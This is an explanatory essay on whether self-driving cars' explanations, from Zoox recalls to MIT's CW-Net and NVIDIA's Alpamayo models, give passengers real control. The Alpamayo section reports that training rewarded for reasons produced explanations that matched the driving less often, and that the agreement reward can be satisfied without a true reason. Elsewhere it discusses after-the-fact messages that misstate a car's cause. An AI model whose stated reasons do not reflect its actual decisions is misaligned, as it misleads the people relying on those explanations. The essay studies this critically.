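# Explanations of self-driving car decisions and whether they give passengers meaningful control

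## How a self-driving car decides, and what explanation and control mean

A self-driving car has software that can steer, accelerate and brake by itself, at least on some roads. Companies in several cities now sell rides in robotaxis, which are self-driving cars with nobody in the driver's seat. Many self-driving cars also display or announce what they are doing to the people inside, such as waiting for a pedestrian or slowing for a red light. Researchers have mostly recommended these explanations as a way to earn trust and to work out who is responsible after a crash. Whether an explanation also gives a passenger any control over the car depends on how the car reaches its decisions and on what "control" means.

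Suppose a driverless car on a clear road brakes hard enough to lock its passenger's seat belt, then picks up speed again. Why did it do that?

Hively (2026) reports in *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* that some riders have experienced sudden stops, wrong turns and crashes. Mogg (2026) describes in *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* how hard braking has injured safety drivers, the trained people who watch the system in a test car and can take the wheel. Richman (2026) adds in *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* that some of these drivers needed months away from work.

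The best-documented case is Zoox, Amazon's self-driving car company. In May 2024 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), began investigating Zoox cars that had braked without warning and been hit from behind by motorcyclists. According to NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025), by the time the agency closed the case it had found that Zoox cars contributed to four collisions, all with people unprotected by a car body, such as cyclists or motorcyclists. Three of the four caused injuries. Zoox recalled the software in 258 vehicles, and the reporters Shepardson and Sophia (2025) describe the two faults it fixed. The software reacted too cautiously when the light had just turned green and a cyclist was in or near an adjacent crosswalk. It also wrongly predicted a collision and braked when a motorcyclist or cyclist was approaching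 fast from behind.

A passenger looking forward during that second fault could have seen an empty road, because the cause of the braking was behind the car. The braking was also a mistake that made a rear-end crash more likely.

### From sensors to brakes

Driving software turns measurements into movement in several steps. *Explanations in Autonomous Driving*, a literature survey by Omeiza, Webb and colleagues (2021), divides the work into perception (what is around the car), localisation (where the car is), planning (what to do next) and control (turning the plan into steering and braking). It adds system management, which covers data recorders and exchanging information with people.

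Waymo's cars use cameras to read signs and the colours of traffic lights, lidar (a laser scanner) to measure shapes in three dimensions, and radar to measure speed, even through rain and fog. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), one neural network combines the sensor data into a list of objects and "embeddings", long strings of unlabelled numbers that carry information about the scene. A second, slower network, trained with Google's Gemini model, checks the camera images for unusual situations. In Waymo's example of a vehicle on fire, the lanes around it may be physically free, but this network can signal that the car should turn around or go another way. A further component uses the output of both networks to predict what other road users will do and generate a trajectory for the car. The part of the software that chooses this path and speed is called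 the planner, and the steering and brakes follow its plan.

Any of these steps can fail. In July 2026 Zoox recalled the software of 105 robotaxis because it "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke", according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026). That looks like a fault of perception, while the phantom collision with the motorcyclist looks like a fault of prediction. With the cyclist at the crosswalk, the software may well have detected everything correctly and then planned too violent a response, though Zoox's public wording does not settle this. The two braking faults would feel the same to a passenger.

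Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate onboard layer that can overrule the planner. It checks every trajectory against physical limits and traffic law and can block one that breaks a limit or risks a crash. A sudden stop might therefore come from the planner or from the backup layer rejecting the planner's proposal, and in the second case an explanation that covered only the planner would give the wrong cause. Waymo calls the backup layer AI-based and says it uses reinforcement learning, a method that trains software by rewarding good results, so apparently an engineer could not print all of it out as a short list of rules.

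Older driving software was easier to interpret. Waymo once used separate programs to detect pedestrians, track cars and notice when a light turned green, so an engineer investigating why the car braked could start by checking each program's output. The company gave this up because the collection became impossible to maintain, and it now relies on data rather than engineers' assumptions to determine what matters in a scene. As a result, no line of code contains the reason the car braked. Probably nobody at a company with a learned planner ever wrote "brake if a motorcycle approaches from behind at such a speed". The response to motorcycles came from training, which adjusted an enormous number of numerical weights until the car drove well, and no single weight represents "motorcycle".

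Tesla, Wayve and Waabi build "end-to-end" networks, which turn raw sensor data into steering commands, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Waymo objects that it is hard to tell how such a system reaches a decision, and says a purely end-to-end system did not meet its safety bar. Waymo has an interest in saying so, because the standard it recommends favours its own long head start. Axios does not regard the debate as settled.

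As a compromise, Waymo has its model produce named objects and road features alongside the embeddings, so that other software can check them. This makes part of the chain readable, but that part may not be what moved the car, because the unnamed numbers in the embeddings also go into the decision. The network in the car is a small "student" that Waymo trains to imitate a much larger "teacher", so an explanation that engineers got from the teacher would be about a different network.

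### Who has to watch the road

A person's role in the car determines what they can do with an explanation. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the vehicle engineering standards body SAE International, defines the levels usually used to describe these roles, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). Levels 2 to 4 are relevant here. At Level 2, the software steers and manages speed while a human driver supervises it and must be ready to correct it at any moment. At Level 3, the driver may stop supervising but has to take over on request. At Level 4, where Waymo's robotaxis operate, the system does all the driving within certain areas or conditions and brings the car to a safe stop on its own if something fails.

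The levels describe the role that the design gives each party, regardless of what that party does. A driver who stares at a phone while Level 2 software steers is still a driver, though a negligent one. Omeiza and colleagues define a passenger as someone in the vehicle who may interact with its explanations but has no responsibility for any driving operation.

A supervising driver can act on the explanation "braking for a cyclist" by looking for the cyclist and, if there is none, pressing the accelerator. A passenger can look too, but may be unable to do anything more. Zoox's purpose-built vehicle has two benches that face each other and no steering wheel or pedals, according to Fortune (2024). Other cars may also come without a brake pedal. In June 2026 the US Department of Transportation proposed to stop requiring a physical one in autonomous vehicles, Hawkins (2026) reports in *After 3,900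 Waymo Recalls, The US Suggests Removing Brake Requirements For Robotaxis*.

### What counts as an explanation

Omeiza and colleagues use "explanation" broadly, for any information that is offered as all or part of the reason something happened and that its audience can understand. It can be text, speech or pictures. It is useful to separate a car's explanations by the question they answer. "The car is braking" answers *what*. "The software predicted that a motorcycle would hit the car from behind" answers *why*. A passenger might also ask *why not something else*, such as why the car did not slow down gently or move over. Answers to this last question are harder to produce because they have to describe what the software would have done with other inputs or how it ranked the alternatives. They are also the most helpful for building a mental model, which is a person's working idea of how the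 car decides, used to predict what it will do.

The broad definition does not require the reason to be true. After the phantom collision, for example, the screen could show "Slowing for traffic". The passenger might believe it because traffic is common, even though the message has nothing to do with what happened. A *faithful* explanation names what caused the decision. An *after-the-fact* explanation is a plausible reason produced by a process separate from the decision, and it may or may not match the cause.

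The term "after-the-fact explanation" is slightly misleading, because what matters is whether the explanation draws on what caused the car's action, not when it is given. Omeiza and colleagues discuss the Molly problem, a scenario in which an unoccupied self-driving car hits a girl crossing the road and nobody sees it. Investigators would have to reconstruct what the car observed, and the rules it acted on, from its records. They might do that weeks later and still get a faithful explanation. A sentence that appears on the screen while the car is still braking can be after-the-fact if the software that wrote it had no access to what triggered the braking. This could happen in a car like Waymo's, because the company says that its vision-language model, the component best suited to describing a scene in words, is too slow for real-time control.

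Engineers can test whether an explanation is faithful by changing the supposed cause and checking whether the decision changes too. In a well-known example, an image classifier that seemed very good at telling wolves from huskies was responding to snow in the background, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs. It labeled huskies in the snow as wolves, so an explanation that cited the animal's muzzle would have been convincing but false. If an explanation attributes a car's braking to a motorcycle, engineers can remove the motorcycle from a recorded scene, run the software again and see whether the car still brakes.

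### Trusting the car and feeling in control of it

Omeiza and colleagues, following earlier work on automation, define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Designers should want calibrated trust, which is high where the system is reliable and low where it is not. Without calibration, people leave a good system unused or rely on it for things it cannot do. An after-the-fact explanation can do harm because it may raise trust just when the software has made an error.

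Perceived control is how much control a person feels they have, whatever they can in fact change. It is different from trust, since most airline passengers trust the pilot without feeling that they control the plane. It can also differ from real control. A screen full of detail about the surrounding traffic might make a passenger feel involved without letting them change any of the car's decisions. Sometimes the feeling is accurate. *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems* (Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with Tesla drivers, some of whom had felt safe even when the car braked in ways they did not want, because they could override it with a pedal. A Zoox passenger has no pedal and cannot override the car this way.

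### Three things people mean by control

The most familiar kind of control is over steering and braking. The driver of a Level 2 car has this control and must use it, while a robotaxi passenger usually has none.

A passenger may still be able to ask the car to stop, take another route or drive more gently. These requests change the planner's goals but leave the moment-to-moment driving to the software, which determines how to carry them out and may delay or reject them. Robotaxi services offer some commands of this kind, though their effect on the trip varies considerably.

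Meaningful human control is a more abstract idea from the debate on autonomous weapons. Campaigners and governments wanted humans to remain in control of lethal force, and responsible for it, but nobody had said precisely what that required. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set out to provide a theory that would also cover self-driving cars. They first argue that having a human "in the loop" is not enough. A person whose whole task is to press a button when a light comes on is in the loop, but may know too little to press it for a good reason, or may influence only the parts of the process that matter least.

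Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven base their alternative on an account of moral responsibility by the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza. On that account, people are responsible for an action if the mechanism behind it responds to reasons well enough and is their own. Someone whose agoraphobia keeps them from going outside to help a stranger sees the reason to help but cannot act on it, so the first condition fails. The second fails when someone has been brainwashed, because the mechanism is not their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the machine as part of the mechanism through which people act, and they arrive at two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

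The first, *tracking*, requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances and to the facts that bear on them. They express the requirement about facts with two conditionals from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Let P be some fact that matters morally.

- If P were not the case, the system would not register P.
- If P were the case, the system would register P.

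The system's behaviour must also change when the relevant human reasons change. In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) compare this to a thermometer, whose mercury column moves with the temperature but not when only the humidity changes. The wolf classifier fails this test because it responds to the snow. The Zoox software fails it in the motorcycle case because it registered an imminent collision from behind when there was none, which breaks the first conditional. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow for a reasonable threshold of reliability, so a single error does not put a system out of human control, though where to set the threshold is a matter of judgement.

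The second requirement is *tracing*. At least one person who designs, programs, operates or uses the system must understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and must also understand that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects. Tracing fails if these two kinds of understanding are split between people, for example if the programmers know the software's limits but think safety is the operator's business, while the operator accepts responsibility but overestimates the software. Tracing also requires someone who was able and motivated to prevent a fault, so it isn't enough for a company to answer for the fault afterwards, as it does in a recall.

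Neither requirement mentions the passenger. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave open whose reasons the system should track, so long as they are human. For cars, they suggest that these reasons include society's traffic rules, but perhaps not an individual driver's interpretation of them. A robotaxi could therefore be under meaningful human control, through its engineers, its operator and the law, while its passenger can change nothing. This is consistent with the theory, which is about responsibility. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues argue that a person's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system, which would relieve the passenger of nearly all responsibility. But knowing that the car is under meaningful human control doesn't tell a passenger what they can do about the braking.

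### A test for control over a decision

For the passenger's question something more concrete is necessary. The sections that follow use a test of their own, which none of the works above proposes. A person controls a decision of the car if all of these hold:

1. They learn of the decision in time to do something about it.
2. What they learn is true.
3. They have a command that can change the decision.
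4. The car obeys that command safely.

The test applies to one decision at a time, so a passenger may control where the car drops them off but not how it brakes. An explanation can help with only the first two conditions, because even the best explanation does not create a command or make the car carry one out.

The second condition matters because a passenger who believes a false message will press the stop button when there is no need and leave it alone when there is. The button still works, but using it this way is not far from pressing it because a light came on. The fourth condition includes the word "safely" because a car that stopped dead in a fast lane on command would endanger everyone. A better design responds to the command with a minimal risk manoeuvre, the car's own procedure for stopping safely, which takes time and may end somewhere the passenger did not choose.

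The passenger in the braking car does not meet the first condition, because they learn of the decision only when they feel the seat belt tighten, after it has been carried out. No wording on the screen could change that, and a brake pedal would not have helped much either. Aviation has dealt with decisions this fast for a long time. Pilots can override the system that steers an airliner away from a collision, but according to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, the default in a split-second emergency is to defer to it. Much of the pilot's responsibility is then to check beforehand whether the system will let them do what they ought to do, and its designers have a duty to make that check possible. A passenger's closest equivalent is choosing, before the trip, whether to get in and how the car should drive.

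## A test car that decides through named concepts

One way to make a car's explanations true is to build a planner that can decide only through the things it displays. Researchers from MIT and Motional, a robotaxi company, tried this in a real test car with a system called CW-Net (concept-wrapper network), which they published in *Nature* on 2 September 2026. An earlier version appeared as a 2024 preprint by Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*.

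The screen in the test car listed concepts such as "close to cyclist" and "approaching stopped vehicle", each with a percentage. Kenny and colleagues call these explanations "causally faithful" because the planner picks its path from the concept scores and nothing else. Tomov (2026), in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, contrasts this with systems that explain themselves in sentences, which can be easy to understand and still be inaccurate. (Tomov works at Motional and is one of the researchers behind CW-Net.)

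### How the planner picks a path

CW-Net modifies an existing planner. The original planner receives a description of the scene from the perception software, including the car itself, other road users, the map and the route. One network proposes a set of candidate paths, each specifying the car's position at each moment and therefore its speed. A second network condenses the scene into an embedding, *h*. A third combines *h* with each candidate path τᵢ to produce another embedding, *zᵢ*, which represents that path in that scene. A reward layer then turns each *zᵢ* into a number that estimates how closely the path resembles what a human driver would do. The planner chooses the path with the highest number.

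Motional used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers people's goals from their behaviour, to train this planner on 80 hours of expert driving. Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues had already used a planner of this type to drive a car on the Las Vegas Strip (*Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2022).

An engineer can see which path got the highest reward, but cannot read the reason from the unlabelled numbers in *zᵢ*. CW-Net removes the reward layer and puts two new parts in its place. The first is a concept classifier, *C*, which turns *zᵢ* into a score for each named concept. The second is a new reward layer, *R′*, which receives only those scores. If *E* is the network that produces *zᵢ*, the selection rule is:

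chosen path = the τᵢ with the highest *r′ᵢ*, where *r′ᵢ* = *R′*(*C*(*E*(*h*, τᵢ)))

Kenny and colleagues trained the two new parts together. The classifier had to match labels for the type of each recorded scene, and the reward layer had to choose the same path as the original planner. They left the rest of the network unchanged, so a company could add CW-Net to a planner it has already trained.

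In an invented example, a van has stopped in the car's lane, a cyclist is to the left, and the planner considers three paths. Suppose, for simplicity, that the reward layer multiplies each concept's score by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The weights are −1 for "close to another vehicle", +2 for "approaching stopped vehicle" and −3 for "close to cyclist". The second weight is positive because human drivers usually slow down in such scenes, so a path that slows down is more like theirs.

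| Path | Close to another vehicle | Approaching stopped vehicle | Close to cyclist | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep going | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.4 |
| Brake behind the van | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Slow down and pass on the left | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | −1.1 |

The car brakes instead of driving round the van because of the cyclist. Without the cyclist, the last path would have scored 0.1 for "close to cyclist", like the others, its reward would have been 1.0, and the car would have taken it. In the test car, the screen showed the scores of the chosen path, which here would be 40%, 80% and 10%. Someone reading them would conclude that the car braked for a stopped vehicle and that the cyclist hardly mattered.

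Even when every score is correct, the display is better at explaining why the car braked than why it didn't go round. CW-Net also scores the paths it rejects, and a different display could use those scores. The scores are less useful when the fault lies in the list of candidate paths, because the network that proposes them doesn't use the concepts. If no candidate included a gentle stop, the scores would not show that.

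### Whether a score means what its label says

Kenny and colleagues first tested the planner in simulation on nuPlan, a large driving benchmark. The original planner was competitive with the best entries in the nuPlan challenge, though slightly weak at starting from a standstill. Adding CW-Net changed each measure of driving performance by less than 1%.

The concept classifier did much worse. On scenes outside its training data, its mean accuracy was 54%. On average, it found 77% of the real cases of a concept (recall), but only 23% of its reports were correct (precision). If these averages held for a single concept present in 100 scenes, the classifier would find 77 of them and raise about 258 false alarms. For "close to cyclist", the precision was 0.00, so practically every report of a nearby cyclist was wrong.

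These figures come from the 2024 preprint, and accounts of the *Nature* version repeat only some of them. Tomov repeats the difference of under 1% in driving. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* omits the accuracy, precision and recall, but reports that training on 130 million examples lets the classifier identify concepts accurately. However, The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* mentions that the published supplement still shows classification errors. The concept figures may well have improved since 2024, so they may describe only the preprint's system.

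The preprint's results are odd because the planner drives almost exactly as before, even though it decides by means of concepts that it often gets wrong. The new reward layer had a "ranker accuracy" of 0.94 to 0.95, which apparently means that it picked the original planner's path about 19 times out of 20. The concept scores were the layer's only input, so they must have contained good information.

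A likely answer is that the scores carry information that their labels don't cover. Researchers call this leakage and have studied it in concept bottleneck models, the family of networks on which CW-Net draws. These models first predict a set of named concepts, then use them to produce an answer. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the concepts covers. In training, the model can learn to shift its tumour grade score slightly when the cancer seems to have spread. This improves its recommendations, but a doctor who corrects the tumour grade by hand would then also change the information about spread contained in that score.

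Parisini and colleagues also demonstrate the effect in a toy problem with two concepts, where the right answer is "yes" if at least one of them is present. When training put little weight on getting the concepts right, the model's score for the first concept resembled the final answer more than it resembled the concept. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) concludes that leakage prevents anyone from reading a concept's score as the probability that the concept is present. A dashboard reading of "close to another vehicle, 72%" would then not mean a 72% chance that another vehicle is close.

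Neither work discusses CW-Net, so applying their findings to it is an inference. Parisini and colleagues find that leakage arises when the list of concepts is incomplete, when the scores can hold too much detail, or when training does too little to enforce the concepts. CW-Net seems to meet all three conditions. A list of scene types is unlikely to contain everything that matters for steering. The reward layer apparently receives the classifier's raw scores, before they are converted into percentages, and these can hold a lot of detail. Kenny and colleagues also trained the classifier and the reward layer together, which pushed the classifier towards passing on whatever helped to pick the right path.

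A label such as "approaching stopped vehicle" describes a recorded scene, but the planner has to choose between several paths within that scene. If the classifier gave every path the scene's label, all the paths would get the same scores and the reward layer could not choose between them. The scores therefore have to differ between paths, but the scene's label does not determine how. The differences probably come mostly from the other training goal, imitating the original planner.

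The claim of causal faithfulness still holds in the narrow sense, because the decision passes through the scores, and if they had been different enough, the planner would have chosen another path. But the architecture doesn't guarantee that the words a passenger or driver reads next to a score describe what the score responds to.

Engineers could check the labels by changing one concept score in a recorded stop and seeing whether the planner's choice changes as the label suggests. Parisini and colleagues regard performance under such interventions as the only robust indicator that a concept bottleneck model is interpretable. They also point out that a model cannot leak if the designer trains its two parts separately and lets only a yes or no through for each concept. Leakage usually improves a model's performance, so a version of CW-Net without it might well drive worse. Leakage could also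 partly account for the reassuring figure of under 1%.

### Three stops on a private track

CW-Net chose the car's path only on private ground. According to the preprint, all the tests took place "on a closed course or private lot", and MIT News also places the road tests on a private track. Tomov writes that the team collected data both on a private track and on public roads around Las Vegas, but according to The Rundown, a person drove the car manually during the public-road recordings. The team used those recordings in an online study.

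Three people rode in the car during the tests. An experienced safety driver switched on self-driving mode at the start of each run, a support engineer set the destinations, and a researcher directed the testing. A screen showed the objects the car had detected, the planned path and the concept percentages.

In the first case, the car repeatedly stopped shortly before a passenger pick-up and drop-off zone. The driver thought the zone was the cause, but the screen showed a high score for "close to another vehicle", and cars were parked beside the test car. After the driver took the wheel and moved the car further away from them, the score fell and the car started moving again in self-driving mode. Across the tests, the score for this concept also predicted when the car would stop and start.

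This is good evidence that the parked cars caused the stop. It is weaker evidence for CW-Net's design because, according to a footnote in the preprint, this test used a variant in which the original planner drove and the concept scores went only to the screen. The explanation was useful and probably correct, but it lacked the guarantee that is supposed to distinguish CW-Net from other methods.

In the second case, the car kept stopping next to a traffic cone. The driver reasonably blamed the cone, since nothing else was around. But the score for "approaching stopped vehicle" peaked just before each stop. When the researchers removed the cone and repeated the run, the car stopped in the same place. They aligned the speed curves from the two runs, did the same for the concept score, and measured the distance between each pair of curves. The distances were 1.6 and 1.12, compared with an average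 of more than 200 for random events.

There was no stopped vehicle. The planner had matched the scene to training scenes with a vehicle stopped ahead, and it behaved as people had in those scenes. The explanation was wrong about the road but, if the label can be trusted, accurate about the planner. This is useful to an engineer, who now knows which error to look for, but it would be less useful to someone who takes the screen as a report on the traffic.

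Removing the cone ruled out the driver's theory, but did not show that "stopped vehicle" was the right name for what the planner had detected. Something at that spot triggered the score, and the screen did not show what it was. Kenny and colleagues acknowledge this limit: CW-Net can attribute a stop to the scene's similarity to training scenes with a stopped vehicle, but cannot explain why the scenes register as similar. A motorist would therefore have to drive the car to find out where else it would brake unnecessarily.

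### The cyclist whom the planner ignored

The third case is the most important because the car behaved correctly. The safety driver approached a cyclist and switched on self-driving mode at a speed that felt safe, and that speed determined how fast the car drove afterwards. The car stopped for the cyclist every time, so anyone watching would have concluded that it had recognised the cyclist and planned accordingly.

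The score for "close to cyclist" stayed below 1% throughout. The driver noticed this during the tests and began to switch on self-driving mode at lower speeds. Kenny and colleagues then investigated and found that the perception software had detected the cyclist, but the planner's input had no suitable way to represent cyclists. The planner therefore did not account for the cyclist and chose paths that would have hit them. Built-in safety rules overruled the planner and stopped the car. MIT News describes this as an emergency braking procedure that activated when the car got too close.

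The driver was right to be cautious, but the low score was a weaker reason for caution than it looks. A classifier with a precision of 0.00 for cyclists can give a low score whether or not the planner has taken a cyclist into account. With leakage, the cyclist might have influenced the path through another concept's score, such as "close to another vehicle", and the planner would then have been safer than the screen suggested. Only the later investigation settled the question. The preprint isn't entirely consistent about the cause. Its conclusion suggests that the classifier may have been trained on too few scenes with cyclists, but more such scenes would hardly have helped if the planner's input left cyclists out.

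The case also shows a problem that better concept scores would not fix. CW-Net explains the path that the planner chose, but the car did not follow that path. It stopped because the emergency rules overruled the planner, and this reason was not among the concepts on the screen. The same problem would arise in Waymo's cars whenever the backup layer blocked the planner's path.

In the test car, the planner's choice also passed through another piece of software. *Lab2Car* (Heim, Suárez-Ruiz et al., 2024) describes the "wrapper" that Motional uses to try out experimental planners on real cars. The wrapper treats the planner's path as a rough sketch. It uses the sketch and the surrounding obstacles to set limits on where the car may be at each moment, then computes its own smooth path within those limits.

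The wrapper can change the driving a great deal. Heim and colleagues tested it on a different learned planner, Urban Driver, in simulations of 1,602 recorded scenes of 30 seconds each. When the wrapper followed the sketch and ignored obstacles, the car averaged 0.057 frontal collisions and 215 metres per scene. With all the limits switched on, the better of two versions averaged 0.008 collisions and 136 metres. The limits therefore prevented about six out of seven frontal collisions but cut the distance travelled by more than a third. Much of the slowing and stopping must have come from the wrapper, so even a perfectly faithful explanation of Urban Driver would have missed it.

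The display could fix this by reporting when another system has changed or replaced the planner's path. That would be easier than explaining a neural network, because the software can compare the two paths and the limits in Lab2Car are explicit. In the cyclist case, a message that the emergency system had stopped the car would have alerted the driver on the first run, and more clearly than a percentage that didn't rise.

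### What the online studies measured

One safety driver's change of mind could be a fluke, so Kenny and colleagues also ran an online study in which 120 people followed a reconstruction of the three cases from the driver's position. One group received CW-Net's explanation, and the other received a generic explanation so that both groups had a similar amount to take in. Participants then rated how far they agreed with the driver's original, mistaken belief, for example that the cone had caused the stop. The average rating was 3.37 with CW-Net's explanation and 5.46 with the generic one, a large difference of about 1.6 standard deviations.

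The result is believable but narrower than the improvement in mental models claimed in the preprint's title. The researchers had picked situations in which the driver was wrong and the screen pointed to a better answer (they dropped a fourth situation from the study), so anyone who believed the screen would do well. The study had no group that saw a made-up concept with a high percentage, and such a group might have abandoned the driver's belief just as readily. With a precision of 23%, it matters a lot what people do when the screen is wrong. Other researchers have asked passengers about this directly.

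People who agree less with a wrong theory may still be unable to predict what the car will do next. The *Nature* version appears to address this with different studies. According to The Rundown, one involved nine Motional experts and 30 people without expertise. Another compared the concept explanations with information about speed and steering, and had 99 participants after the researchers excluded those who failed attention checks. People predicted the car's behaviour better with the concepts, including during surprising events. The Rundown does not mention the 120-person study, so that study's figures, like those for the classifier, come from the preprint.

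Comparing the concepts with speed and steering readings is a fairer test than comparing them with a generic message, since those readings also help people guess what a car will do. But the study of 99 people used recordings from public roads, in which a human was driving. If the researchers didn't re-simulate those drives with the planner in charge, the concept scores can't have caused the movements that participants were predicting. The concepts would have helped participants by describing the traffic well, which isn't evidence that they reflect how the planner decides.

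### A driver with a wheel and pedals

Everyone whom CW-Net helped on the track could act on that help. The safety driver could brake, steer, and decide when and at what speed to hand over to the software. In the cyclist case, the driver comes close to passing the four-part test for control over a decision, but only for the decision of how fast to start the next run. The driver learned about the planner's weakness in time to make that decision, the information turned out to be true, and the car kept to the speed the driver set.

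It is much less clear that the driver could have used the scores to step in during a stop. According to the researchers' project page, cited by The Rundown, drivers needed time to interpret the percentages, and a commercial version would have to avoid distracting them. The driver recognized the cyclist problem "over time", in repeated runs past a cyclist on a closed course, with an engineer and a researcher in the car. When the driver suspected the parked cars, he or she could take the wheel, move the car and try again.

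A robotaxi passenger usually experiences a particular strange stop only once. They can't test an explanation by moving the car slightly to the left to see whether the score drops, or by getting out and removing the cone. Kenny and colleagues suggest that CW-Net could build passengers' trust and understanding by helping them anticipate the car's decisions, especially when it drives conservatively or gets stuck. They may be right, but their tests put people in the driver's position, including in the online tests. The most useful thing CW-Net revealed was a reason to trust the planner less. The safety driver could respond by slowing down, which a robotaxi passenger can't do.

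## Driving models that state their reasons in words

Passengers would probably find a sentence easier to understand than CW-Net's percentages. In 2023 the British company Wayve introduced LINGO-1, a model that commented on driving and answered questions about it, such as why the car was slowing down. LINGO-1 did not drive, so its comments, even when accurate, could not have caused the car's actions. Newer models both write a reason and plan a path, usually in that order. Engineers call them vision-language-action models because they take in images and text and produce words and driving actions.

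Experiments from 2026 found that some driving models partly base their actions on the reasons they write beforehand, while others hardly do. Writing the reason first makes the car look as if it acts on that reason in both cases.

### From camera images to a sentence and a path

The chip company NVIDIA has published the most detail about a model of this kind, in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025). The model divides camera images into patches and turns them into tokens, the units that a language model processes. Its language model receives these tokens, the car's recent movements and, optionally, a navigation instruction. It writes a short reason, for example that the car should move left because a stopped truck blocks the right side of the lane.

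A second, smaller network, the "action expert", produces the path. It refines random numbers in five to ten steps into 64 pairs of values, one for each tenth of a second. Each pair consists of an acceleration and a curvature (how sharply the car turns), and a simple formula for vehicle motion converts the pairs into positions on the road. The whole calculation takes 99 milliseconds on a powerful graphics processor, including 70 to write the reason. NVIDIA also tested the model in a car, which drove through city traffic without human intervention.

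If *o* stands for the images and recent movements, *z* for the written reason and *a* for the path, the model works like this:

p(*z*, *a* | *o*) = p(*z* | *o*) · p(*a* | *z*, *o*)

In Alpamayo, the language model writes a reason based on what the cameras recorded, and the action expert chooses a path using both the reason and the recordings. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) reports that the action expert has access to all of the language model's stored intermediate results, which cover the images as well as the sentence. In CW-Net, by contrast, only the concept scores reach the final choice. Alpamayo's action expert could learn to rely on the sentence, or to plan from the images and make little use of the sentence, and a passenger reading the sentence could not tell which it had learned.

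### Where the reasons come from

A model learns from examples how to write reasons, and *Alpamayo-R1* criticises the examples in older datasets. Some contained only advice to be cautious. Others gave sunny weather or wide roads as reasons, or explained a decision by something that happened after it.

NVIDIA's labelling procedure is designed to prevent this. Each label is based on a moment about half a second before the car starts to react to something. An annotator lists the things that might matter in the two seconds before that moment, such as a pedestrian at a crosswalk or the colour of a traffic light. The annotator then watches the next six seconds, chooses what the driver did from a list of seven decisions about speed and eight about steering, and writes a sentence linking the decision to things already on their list. A second annotator checks the result, and experienced auditors recheck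 10% to 20% of the labels.

People verified about a tenth of the data, and general-purpose models such as GPT-5 labelled the rest in a similar way, for a total of 700,000 video segments. GPT-5 also graded the labels by answering true-or-false questions about them, and its grades matched human graders' 92% of the time. The structured labels scored more than twice as high as free-form ones for cause and effect.

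But these labels are an observer's account of why somebody else drove as they did, so a model that learned perfectly from them would write what a careful observer might write about a good driver. Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues (2026) point out in *CARE-Drive* that training on such explanations gives no direct evidence that the model's reasons influence its decisions.

### Rewarding agreement between reason and path

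After learning from examples, Alpamayo-R1 still sometimes wrote one thing and planned another. At a stop sign, for instance, the reason correctly included driving on after the stop, but the path ended halfway and never resumed. NVIDIA therefore added reinforcement learning with three rewards:

- A large reasoning model compares the written reason with the label and gives it a score from 0 to 5.
- A program translates the path into simple manoeuvres, such as gentle braking or steering left, and compares them with the manoeuvre described in the reason. The reward is 1 if both speed and steering match, and 0 otherwise.
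- The path earns more if it stays close to the human driver's, avoids collisions and has no abrupt movements.

NVIDIA tested combinations of these rewards on a small version of the model:

| Training | Path error | Reason score (0–5) | Agreement of reason and path | Close encounters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Examples only | 2.12 m | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| Reward for reasons | 2.19 m | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
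| Rewards for reasons and agreement | 1.92 m | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| All rewards, including safety | 1.94 m | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

When training rewarded only the stated reasons, the reasons became much better but matched the driving less often. Anyone judging the model by those reasons would have thought it had improved a great deal, even though its path error had grown slightly.

The agreement reward fixes the mismatch, but it checks only the action stated in the sentence. If the car brakes for a parked van and the sentence gives a cyclist as the reason, the agreement is still 1. The language model can also earn the reward by learning to predict the path the system would have chosen anyway, since the sentence and the path come from the same images.

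NVIDIA released the next version in March 2026, and NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 1.5* (2026) reports that it was also trained with reinforcement learning. NVIDIA announced the latest model, Alpamayo 2 Super, in June 2026 in *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training*. It has about three times as many parameters as its predecessors and covers all sides of the car. According to NVIDIA's *LLM Info*, it was trained on roughly 115,000 hours of video and 3.7 million written reasons. It can also draw a box around the object an answer refers to, so a reviewer can check, for example, which cyclist it means.

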